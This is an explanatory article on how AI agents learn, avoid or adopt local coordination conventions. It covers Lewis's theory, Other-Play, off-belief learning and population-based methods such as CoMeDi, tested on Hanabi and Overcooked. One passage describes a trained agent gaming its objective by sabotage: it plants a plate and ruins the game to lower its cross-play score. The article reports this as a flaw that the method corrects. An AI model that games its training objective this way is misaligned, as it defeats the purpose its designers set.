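# How AI agents can detect, adopt and be tested on local coordination conventions

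## What a local convention is and why an agent cannot work it out alone

A local convention is a self-sustaining practice that solves a coordination problem in one group, though another practice would also have worked if everyone had used it. Examples include which side people keep to in a corridor, who rings back when a telephone call drops, and what a hand signal means on a building site. People who live with such practices seldom think about them. An AI agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions from what it observes, does not know them at first. It has to find out which practice applies, behave acceptably until it knows, and decide whether to follow the practice. Its failures are often convention errors, which are behaviours that would coordinate well under some other convention but not under the local one. A robot that walks well makes this error if it keeps right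 among people who keep left.

### Lewis's definition

Most philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which two or more people must each choose an action, the outcome depends on what all of them do, their interests largely coincide, and more than one combination of choices would work. In one of his examples, local telephone calls in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut out without warning after three minutes. If both parties rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents came to follow a habit in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. Newcomers heard about the habit or picked it up, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended. It would have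 worked nearly as well for the called party to ring back, or the older of the two.

Lewis's full definition applies to a group whose members repeatedly face the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if almost all of them conform to it, almost all expect the others to conform, and they rank the possible outcomes in much the same way. They must also want any other person to conform when almost everyone else does. There must be a second regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have wanted people to follow if almost everyone had been following it. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

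The practice continues because people conform when they expect others to, and each act of conformity gives everyone a little more reason to expect the next. The economist H. Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes a convention as customary, expected and self-enforcing. It can continue this way however it started. Lewis imagines four campers who agree to look for firewood in four different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them has been replaced by a man who never heard of it, yet each still searches in his own direction because he will have that ground to himself.

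The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records objections to virtually every clause of this definition, and some of them matter for a newcomer. Margaret Gilbert points out that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even though few people still send them, so a newcomer who only counts what people do will miss it. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members speak their language by convention but believe, as a matter of religion, that it is the only possible one. If Burge is right, people can follow a convention while sincerely denying that there was ever an alternative, so it is safer to ask them what they do than whether they have a convention. Others, including Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees. That seems correct. The more one practice has in its favour, the better an outsider's chance of guessing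 it from the task, so guessing is hardest when the alternatives are equally good.

### Two people in a corridor

Suppose two people walk towards each other along a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, but end up face to face if one keeps left and the other right. A clean pass scores 1 for each person and a failure scores 0, with the first person's score written first.

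| | Second person keeps left | Second person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First person keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First person keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which people do best by matching their choices and more than one match would work. In the top left cell, either person would have scored 0 instead of 1 if they alone had chosen differently, so neither has any reason to change. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium, and the bottom right cell is one for the same reason. Lewis sets a slightly stricter condition, that nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. Both cells meet it because the two people's scores rise and fall together.

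An agent that knows this table perfectly still has no reason to choose one side over the other. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the table for left is equally an argument for right. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory of how rational players should select an equilibrium, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under their theory each player in a game with this structure should randomise. Two people who each toss a coin pass cleanly half the time, so they average 0.5, whereas either convention would have given them 1.

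Thinking harder about the other person's thinking doesn't help either. I keep left if I expect you to, and you keep left if you expect me to, and I may work out what you expect by retracing your reasoning about mine. In Lewis's account, this reasoning turns an expectation about an expectation into a forecast of what the other person will do. But someone must already have an expectation for the reasoning to start from, and that has to come from outside the game.

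People use salience and precedent to predict which option others will choose. Salience is the tendency of an option to stand out. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without arranging it, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. The philosopher David Lewis treats precedent as a special kind of salience, in which an option stands out because it worked last time.

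Both depend on things the people involved already share. Lewis shows how easily a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line dropped, and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line drops, the precedent could be that I ring back or that the original caller does. Lewis answers that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people also have to coordinate on which patterns to carry forward. An agent with a very different history from theirs may well notice different patterns. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* repeats Sugden's observation that even a human driver new to a country may struggle to tell whether a convention is in operation at all, let alone which one.

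### Laws, morals, orders and technical facts

An agent in a new place will meet many regularities, only some of which are conventions. A useful test is whether a person should switch if everyone else did the opposite. They should if the regularity is a convention, but if it is a technical fact they should carry on as before. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of loosening a stuck jar lid in hot water. Children learn the trick from their parents, but it works whatever the neighbours do, and separate societies are likely to discover it independently. An agent can work out that kind of regularity alone, by experiment.

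Moral norms also hold whatever others do, or at least people treat them that way. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel asked young children about acts such as hitting another child and wearing pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by their fourth birthday. They judged that hitting would be wrong in another school and even if the teacher allowed it, but that acts like wearing pyjamas were wrong only where a rule forbade them. Researchers disagree about how well this distinction holds across cultures. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argue that people outside the West count a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs. Turiel's category of conventions is also broader than Lewis's, because it includes rules, such as a ban on chewing gum in class,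 that need not solve any coordination problem.

Social norms of cooperation, such as keeping a shared bathroom clean, also differ from conventions in their incentives. Once others follow a convention, following it is in a person's immediate interest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes that this is usually not true of norms of this kind, because someone who expects everybody else to clean is tempted to leave it to them.

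A law or an authority's instruction gives people another kind of reason to act, one that doesn't depend on what others do. A fine for sunbathing naked deters people regardless of what others on the beach are wearing. An instruction also lapses when the person who gave it withdraws it, while a convention continues for as long as people expect it to. If a building's management puts up signs saying "keep left" and the staff go on keeping right, keeping right is still the convention there, even though it contradicts the instruction.

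Often, though, they coincide. Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and also because the highway patrol will stop them if they don't. Lewis thinks the second reason changes little, because he would drive on the left if he expected other drivers to, even with the patrol there. So the practice is both a law and a convention. It is also partly technical, since cars with the steering wheel on the left suit a country that drives on the right. A moral norm against endangering people applies on every road, but it requires driving on the right only where others do. The law can also help produce the convention. Experiments in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* found that a legal rule can create a focal point, an option that people converge on because it stands out.

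Philosophers disagree about whether conventions are norms. Lewis held that any convention is socially enforced, because people disapprove of those who break it. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reply that a norm exists where people accept a rule and are ready to criticise those who break it, whereas a convention needs only the conduct, the expectations and the desire to match what others do. Their distinction is more useful for an outsider, because a corridor can have a convention even if nobody would complain when someone broke it, and an agent that learned only from complaints would never find that convention.

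### Self-play, cross-play and best response

Engineers usually train agents for such tasks in simulation, using reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed, towards whatever earned more reward. It needs partners to practise with, and in self-play these are copies of itself.

Self-play has been very successful in games like Go, but Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why that success does not carry over to coordination games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that has fully converged in self-play is safe against any opponent, including a human champion. Self-play gives no such guarantee in coordination games. Copies of a driving agent earn the maximum training score whether they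 all keep left or all keep right. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation, separately trained groups settled on different sides of the road.

The fault shows up in cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. Researchers put the scores in a grid. The diagonal shows how each policy does with its own copies, and the other cells show the mixed pairings. In the corridor, a keep-left policy and a keep-right policy each score 1 with their own copies and 0 with each other. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere suggest that the policies are competent but have learned different conventions. Cross-play misses the fault if every training run settles on the left, because every pairing then scores 1 even though the policies will fail in a building where people keep right.

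A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner or mix of partners. Against someone who always keeps left, the best response is to keep left. Against a mix, it is the policy with the highest average score, and memory can raise that average. Suppose an agent will meet the same partner ten times in a corridor, and the partner is equally likely to be someone who always keeps left or someone who always keeps right. An agent that always keeps left averages 5 clean passes, while one that guesses once and then copies what the partner did averages 9.5. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives its agents a memory of the interaction for this reason, but notes that an agent that has to adapt may score lower against a particular partner than a specialist would. In the corridor, a specialist that always keeps to its partner's side gets 10. An agent that has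 just arrived does not know which partner or mix of partners it faces, so it does not know which policy is the best response.

### What researchers assume about the partner

Researchers study this situation as two problems, which differ in their assumptions about the partner. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its assumptions. The agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or agree on roles with them in advance. It cannot change how they choose or learn, though its actions may influence theirs. All of them share an objective, though some may also have other aims that do not conflict with it. The standard example is a drop-in football match among strangers, where the agent may still use general knowledge, such as that fast players tend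 to make good strikers.

This broad problem fits the stranger in the corridor quite well. It leaves out partners whose aims conflict with the shared task. It also does not specify where the agent should get its hypotheses about its teammates, which is most of the difficulty with local conventions.

Zero-shot coordination is narrower and requires the agent to coordinate with an independently trained partner at their first meeting. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives identical rewards. Researchers test it by pairing agents from separately trained populations, so the partner has been trained on the same task but has no local history. According to Sriraman and colleagues, researchers working on the problem try to avoid conventions that an independently trained partner would be unlikely to find, whereas people often settle on conventions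 that come from their own circumstances and past dealings. For example, hospital porters who have kept left for twenty years will continue to do so even if a newcomer could not have deduced the convention.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

In an invented example, a delivery robot starts work in a hospital where the staff convention is to pass one another either on the left or on the right. The robot knows these are the two possibilities but has no initial reason to favour either. Each time it meets someone, it can pick a side and keep moving, or stop and let the person by. It can also ask a member of staff which side people use, or watch two other people pass each other. The penalty is 10 for a clash, 2 for stopping, 1 for asking and 0.5 for watching one more passage. Staff follow their convention 80% of the time, with exceptions when, for example, someone is steering round a trolley or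 heading for a door. All these figures are illustrative.

The arithmetic is simpler on the assumption that staff who go against the local convention do so knowingly and make room for the robot. The robot then loses 10 whenever it takes the unconventional side, and never when it takes the conventional one. Without that assumption, even a robot certain of the convention would clash on one passage in five, for an average loss of 2, and might as well stop every time.

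Lewis noticed that the confidence a person needs before joining in with a convention depends on how bad it would be to fail to coordinate. The threshold is a little over one half in a simple game like the one in the corridor table, and more than nine tenths in one of Lewis's variants with a heavier penalty.

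## Policies trained to avoid arbitrary conventions

An agent that has to act before it knows the local convention can choose behaviour that works whichever convention applies. In the hospital example, a robot that picks a side at random loses an average of 5, because it loses 10 half the time, while a robot that stops loses 2 wherever it is. Researchers in zero-shot coordination have looked for training methods that find such behaviour automatically. The two main ones are Other-Play and off-belief learning. In Other-Play, an agent practises with partners who may have swapped interchangeable options. In off-belief learning, it learns to infer from a partner's actions only what the rules guarantee. Later methods have beaten their scores, but much of the later work builds on them.

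### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made a small change to self-play. They start from a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its actions and situations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the corridor table is one. In each practice game the algorithm relabels the game separately for each player, so a copy that has learned to keep left may meet one that keeps right. Training then aims for the policy with the highest value of

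J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here J is the average total reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and E_φ is the average over all relabellings φ, each equally likely.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score what it is worth, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Relabelling can swap the nine with one another but never with the tenth. If an agent pulls one of the nine, its partner is equally likely to pull any of them, so it averages 1/9, or about 0.11. If both agents pull the tenth, they score 0.9 every time. Other-Play therefore chooses the tenth lever, whereas self-play would choose one worth 1, because copies that train together can agree on which one to pull.

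The method needs an option that differs from the others, like the odd lever. In the corridor, where left and right are the only options, keeping left, keeping right and tossing a coin all average 0.5 on this measure.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They can also give a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Permuting the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffles them. Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Agents trained on that extra task without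 Other-Play scored 17.65, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 people from a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The trial was small, and players still ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent.

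Other-Play rules out only conventions that depend on telling interchangeable things apart, so its agents can still form others. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled but which no stranger would guess.

### Label-free coordination and ties

The case for Other-Play assumes that designers can agree on a training algorithm but have no common names for the game's actions and situations. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalized this as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same game with everything in it renumbered at random, trains a team on that version, and keeps only one member. The chosen members are then translated back into the original numbering and scored together. The problem is to find the algorithm that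 scores highest on average when every designer uses it.

Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best possible choice. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this argument holds only if Other-Play has a single best policy, and that it sometimes has several. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different levers, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Because they can't tell the levers apart, they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they have two equally good ways to match again, since both can repeat their choice or both can switch. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

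A pair of repeaters averages 0.5, and so does a pair of switchers. Their first round averages 0, but half the time they match and can then be sure of scoring 1 in the second. When a repeater meets a switcher, every first-round match leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. The two policies score equally under Other-Play, and in the experiments different training runs produced different ones.

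This tie disappears with three levers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that players who match can repeat their choice, because switching would leave them two levers to choose between, while players who mismatch can both move to the lever neither has pulled. So whether an agent can avoid arbitrary choices may depend on details as small as the number of levers.

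Treutlein and colleagues also found a way to break ties. A fixed neural network with random weights assigns a number to each possible course of play, and each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. They proved that this solves the label-free problem, but argued that it is not a real solution because the designers have to share the network, which is itself an arbitrary convention. A rule such as "repeat what worked" is easier to defend, because it is close to Lewis's idea of precedent and people who had never met might well arrive at it independently. Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds, though they concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

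### Off-belief learning

Conventions like the "fifth card" hint come from what players read into each other's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses these inferences directly, without needing a list of symmetries. It distinguishes grounded information, which the rules guarantee, from information that depends on an agreement. If a partner in Hanabi points out a green card, the card is certainly green, but the player can infer that it is also playable only if the partners have agreed to hint at playable cards.

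Training proceeds as follows.

1. The designer picks a base policy, usually one that chooses among the legal actions at random.
2. A second model learns to estimate what a player cannot see, such as their own hand in Hanabi, on the assumption that every past action came from the base policy.
3. At each turn in training, the algorithm draws a fictitious state from those estimates. It is a state of the game that fits what the player has observed but may differ from the real one.
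4. The algorithm tries the player's action in the fictitious state, simulates the partner's reply using the policy now in training, and uses the resulting rewards to update that policy.

The agent therefore assumes that the base policy chose past actions and that competent partners will choose future ones. When the base policy is random, its choices don't depend on what the player privately knows, so they reveal nothing about that knowledge. So level 1, the first policy the process produces, interprets actions only literally. It uses any facts an action exposes but infers nothing from the choice to take it.

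In a small game that shows the effect, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but some runs settle on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog", so agents paired across runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. A level-1 Bob interprets the signal as if Alice had chosen it at random, regardless of the animal, so his odds stay even. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Signalling is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice removes the barrier.

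Treating past and future differently is essential here. Under an older approach, cognitive hierarchies, the level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random. Showing the animal to such a partner would waste points, so the agents in this game took the 1 point.

To get level 2, the designer repeats the training with level 1 as the base policy. A level-2 agent expects its partners to have taken useful actions and shared useful facts, so if a partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Each further level adds one more step of interpretation. Hu and colleagues proved that a given base policy leads to only one policy at the next level once the designer has fixed how strongly the agent favours the best action. Separate teams should therefore reach the same conventions in the same order, although in practice small errors made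 the higher levels diverge in the cat-and-dog game.

Their Hanabi scores are below. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
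| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores about three points lower than Other-Play when paired with copies of itself, but higher when paired with the human proxy. Level 2, which adds a little interpretation, accounts for most of the further gain with the proxy.

Off-belief learning does not solve the corridor problem, however. When two players act simultaneously and only once, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can make the players act in turn and hide the first move, but then the second player expects the first to have moved at random and has no reason to prefer either side.

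### Results since 2025

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. Muglich and colleagues had agents learn them instead, using a looser definition in which a relabelling counts as a symmetry if it turns the best-scoring policies into other best-scoring policies, even if it changes the game in other respects. In Hanabi cross-play, a plain self-play method scored 4.02. Adding Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations raised the score to 8.61, while using 11 learned relabellings instead raised it to 21.64. The result was less impressive in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, where cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but the score with an agent's own copies fell from about 162 to 28.

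Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler method that needs no symmetries as input. Many training methods give an agent a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The paper proves that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action. Suppose two actions each score 2 if both players choose the same one and −2 if they choose different ones, while a third scores 1 whatever the partner does. With a small bonus, separate runs commit to different risky actions, but with a large one they all choose the third. An ordinary self-play method with an unusually large bonus set a new record for Hanabi cross-play. Designers still have to check how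 well the shared policy plays, because it can be very bad, as it was in Yokai, a newer test game.

All these scores come from running one team's code with different random seeds, whereas the original aim was for separate teams to build compatible agents. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 variants of Other-Play for Yokai and discarded 11 that played poorly even with their own copies. Among the rest, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. The small difference is encouraging, but one team wrote all the variants using a single learning method. The choice of learning method seems to matter much more, since Other-Play's Hanabi cross-play score was 22.07 in one paper and 8.61 in another.

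Removing arbitrary choices can leave agents with no way to coordinate. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents must pick the same card out of five when each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently. Other-Play stops them from always choosing green, but it gives them no other way to agree. The paper's method lets each agent see which part of the scene its partner is attending to, and trains both to attend to relevant objects. It had the highest cross-play score in this game and in two harder ones. People similarly follow each other's gaze, but a robot would have to estimate a person's attention, whereas these agents receive it directly.

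Language models also use arbitrary conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a written description of the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, but in one game GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted its natural meaning as a dog. Agents that wrote their policies as computer code often matched animals to signals in alphabetical order. This fails if one agent's description is in German, because "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Performance was worse when a model was told that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always turned the light on, which gives Bob no information. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

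In this game, pairs of different models consistently removed the barrier when both were given the same short instruction to reject any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. The instruction plays the same part as the common training algorithm in Other-Play, because separate developers could agree on it in advance without agreeing on any particular signal.

### Partners who follow arbitrary conventions

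People in an existing group have not agreed to follow Other-Play's reasoning. Suppose everyone at a site has always pulled the fourth lever, which pays 1. An Other-Play agent that arrives and pulls the 0.9 lever scores nothing with any of them, while guessing among the nine levers that pay 1 would average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the right choice only with a partner who reasons the same way, and Sriraman and colleagues object that people do not always do so.

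An agent that reads actions literally also misses what people mean by them. Some Hanabi players follow a rule that any card a partner hints at will eventually be playable. A level-1 agent that receives such a hint learns the card's colour but not that the card will be playable. Higher-level agents infer some of this meaning, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that experienced human players rely on conventions more than agents at any level measured.

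Still, an agent with no local knowledge has to start somewhere, and the alternative to a convention-free policy is often a guess. How good a starting point the policy is depends on what its safe option requires of the partner. Removing the barrier works with any Bob who can see, and stopping in a corridor works with people who keep to either side, but the 0.9 lever works only if the partner pulls it too. An agent among people has good reason to start with options like the first two, and much less reason to start with one like the lever. Convention-free training also needs no recordings of people, which is why *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi benchmark, includes off-belief learning as a baseline.

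Avoiding arbitrary conventions becomes a handicap if the agent can't later adopt the ones its partners use. A robot that stops at every meeting goes on losing 2 each time, long after it could have learned which side people use. In games that allow partners to build a convention as they play, Hayler and colleagues found that their instruction made models keep choosing the safe option instead of building one. They still prefer this fault to confident reliance on a convention the partner doesn't share, which is reasonable where a clash carries a large penalty. Off-belief learning has the same fault by design. After passing people on the left twenty times without a clash, a level-1 agent would have no more reason than before to expect the next person to pass on that side. Designers could replace the random base policy with a model of how local people behave, so that the agent would interpret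 actions as local people do, but they would first have to obtain that model.

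## Training with partners who follow different conventions

An agent can practise with many arbitrary conventions, rather than avoid them, and learn to recognise which one its partner follows. In the corridor example, it would train with some partners who always keep left and others who always keep right. The agent scores best with this mix of partners if it guesses once and then copies its partner, so it should learn to do this without anyone programming the behaviour.

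### A population and a best response

Most methods of this kind have two stages. Designers first train a population of partners, usually in separate self-play runs, and freeze them so that they stop learning. They then train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the population, looking for the best response to that mix:

π* = argmax_π E_π′∼P [ J(π, π′) ]

Here P is the population, J(π, π′) is the average total reward when policy π plays with partner π′, and E is the average over all partners, each equally likely.

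Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt, and it isn't told which partner it has. Designers usually give it a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier events so that the agent can act differently depending on what has happened. The network doesn't have to calculate explicit probabilities for the conventions a partner may be following.

If every partner in P keeps left, the agent has no reason to watch its partner. It will always keep left, even in a building where everyone keeps right. Much of the research is therefore about how to choose the partners in P.

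The usual test is Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, plate the cooked soup and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. The cooks have to settle who does which job and which way to walk around the counter.

### Partners saved at different stages of training

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 partners in self-play, varying only the random starting point, so that different partners could settle on different conventions. They also kept two earlier copies of each partner, one from before training and one from when it reached half its final score. This gave them 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without extra training.

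In a study of the Fictitious Co-Play agent, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with a behavioural-cloning model of people. Participants also preferred it to all three. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people, while the other agents relied heavily on one pot.

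Without the saved copies, deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and scores with people fell too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training with partners of different skill levels rather than partners with different conventions. An agent may learn to work around a cook who stands still without learning to tell a cook who walks clockwise from one who walks anticlockwise. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also trained agents with varied suboptimal partners, and reports higher scores and fewer collisions in a study with 40 people.

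### Partners chosen to be incompatible

Separate self-play runs can find the same convention again and again. Rewarding partners for acting differently does not reliably solve this, since two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work equally well with the same people. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead look for partners that do badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains the first policy by ordinary self-play and then adds others one at a time. Each new policy πₙ is trained to minimise

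L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α J(πₙ, σ) − β J_M(πₙ, σ)

The first term rewards the policy for playing well with a copy of itself. The second penalises it for playing well with σ, the earlier policy most compatible with it. The weights α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

The third term is meant to prevent sabotage. With only the first two terms, a cook can learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy of the cook picks the plate up, and the two play normally. Any other partner leaves the plate there, and the cook then ruins the game to keep the cross-play score low. Their policies look incompatible even if they divide the work in the same way.

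To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a random mixture of moves from both policies, then switches without warning to normal self-play, where good play earns a reward. J_M is the average reward from that later part. A cook who sees an untouched plate can no longer be sure that sabotage will be rewarded. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players on a short line try to land on the same spot. Without J_M, a player deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. With a suitable weight on J_M, no player did, but doubling that weight made the new policy coincide with the old one in 24% of games.

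The CoMeDi agent for Overcooked was trained to imitate eight conventions built for each kitchen while also playing well with itself. Twenty-five people recruited online then played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in each of two kitchens. In the kitchen where the cooks circle a central counter, teams with the CoMeDi agent served an average of 3.68 dishes, against 2.08 for teams with a self-play agent. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. In a smaller, simpler kitchen, teams with the CoMeDi agent averaged 4.72 and teams with the self-play agent averaged 3.68.

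A further analysis estimated which of the eight conventions each person was closest to. In the circular kitchen, 20 of the 25 people were closest to the first convention, the one that ordinary self-play had found. In the small kitchen, 16 people were closest to the fifth convention, eight to the second, one to the sixth and none to the first. These counts are rough because about half of the observations did not clearly belong to any convention, but they suggest that a designer can't rely on the first convention that training finds.

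The CoMeDi agent had no memory, and one participant complained that it disrupted a flow they had established. In the small kitchen, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood there, because no convention in its training had required it to put the onion down.

### Generating new partners

A population of eight or even 96 partners still leaves out some styles of play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers some of these with a model that can generate new partners. One part of the model compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. The other part predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing a new set of numbers gives a new partner, often with a style between those of recorded players. The agent trains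 with a new partner in every game.

Liang and colleagues tested this method, GAMMA, with 80 people recruited online, who played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent. In the harder of two kitchens, the cooks could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. The table gives the average scores. MEP is a method that rewards a population for keeping its actions varied.

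| Source of partners | Onion kitchen, used directly | Onion kitchen, with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, used directly | Two-soup kitchen, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA helped most where the original population had done badly. Its gain over MEP in the onion kitchen could easily be due to chance, and with human recordings alone it helped in only one kitchen. For the best agent overall, which scored 91.1 and 93.1, the designers trained the model on simulated partners, adjusted it with a few dozen human games, and drew new partners with styles close to the human average.

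People adapt too, so a good team score may partly reflect a person learning to work around the agent. About half the participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked, and their scores improved as the session went on. Participants' ratings help in interpreting the scores, and they generally found the GAMMA agents more adaptable and less frustrating than the agents trained on the same data without GAMMA.

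### Varying the task instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the opposite approach. Their agent trains only with its own copy, but in a different kitchen each time. In place of an average over partners, training maximises an average over tasks m:

J(π) = E_m∼M [ S(π, π, m) ]

S is the score of two copies of the policy in task m, and M is the set of tasks. A program generated the kitchens from about 10¹⁷ possibilities, excluding the standard kitchens used for testing.

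They first tested the idea in a small game where two players must go to different squares. Agents trained on one layout learned rules like "red goes up, blue goes down" and failed with partners who had learned the reverse. Such rules are of little use when the layout keeps changing. Agents trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

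Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play, even though the latter had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a specialist method that adds random actions to a practice partner's play and learns to predict what partners will do. But people rated it above E3T as a partner, and it had the fewest collisions. In 100 new kitchens with simulated partners, both Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

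Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned general habits, such as keeping out of other people's way. Such habits are close to the safe options that convention-free training looks for. However, varying the task can't remove a convention that works in every task. For example, a robot could practise in thousands of corridors of different widths and keep left in all of them.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with partners from other training runs. When both the partners and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied partners and positions.

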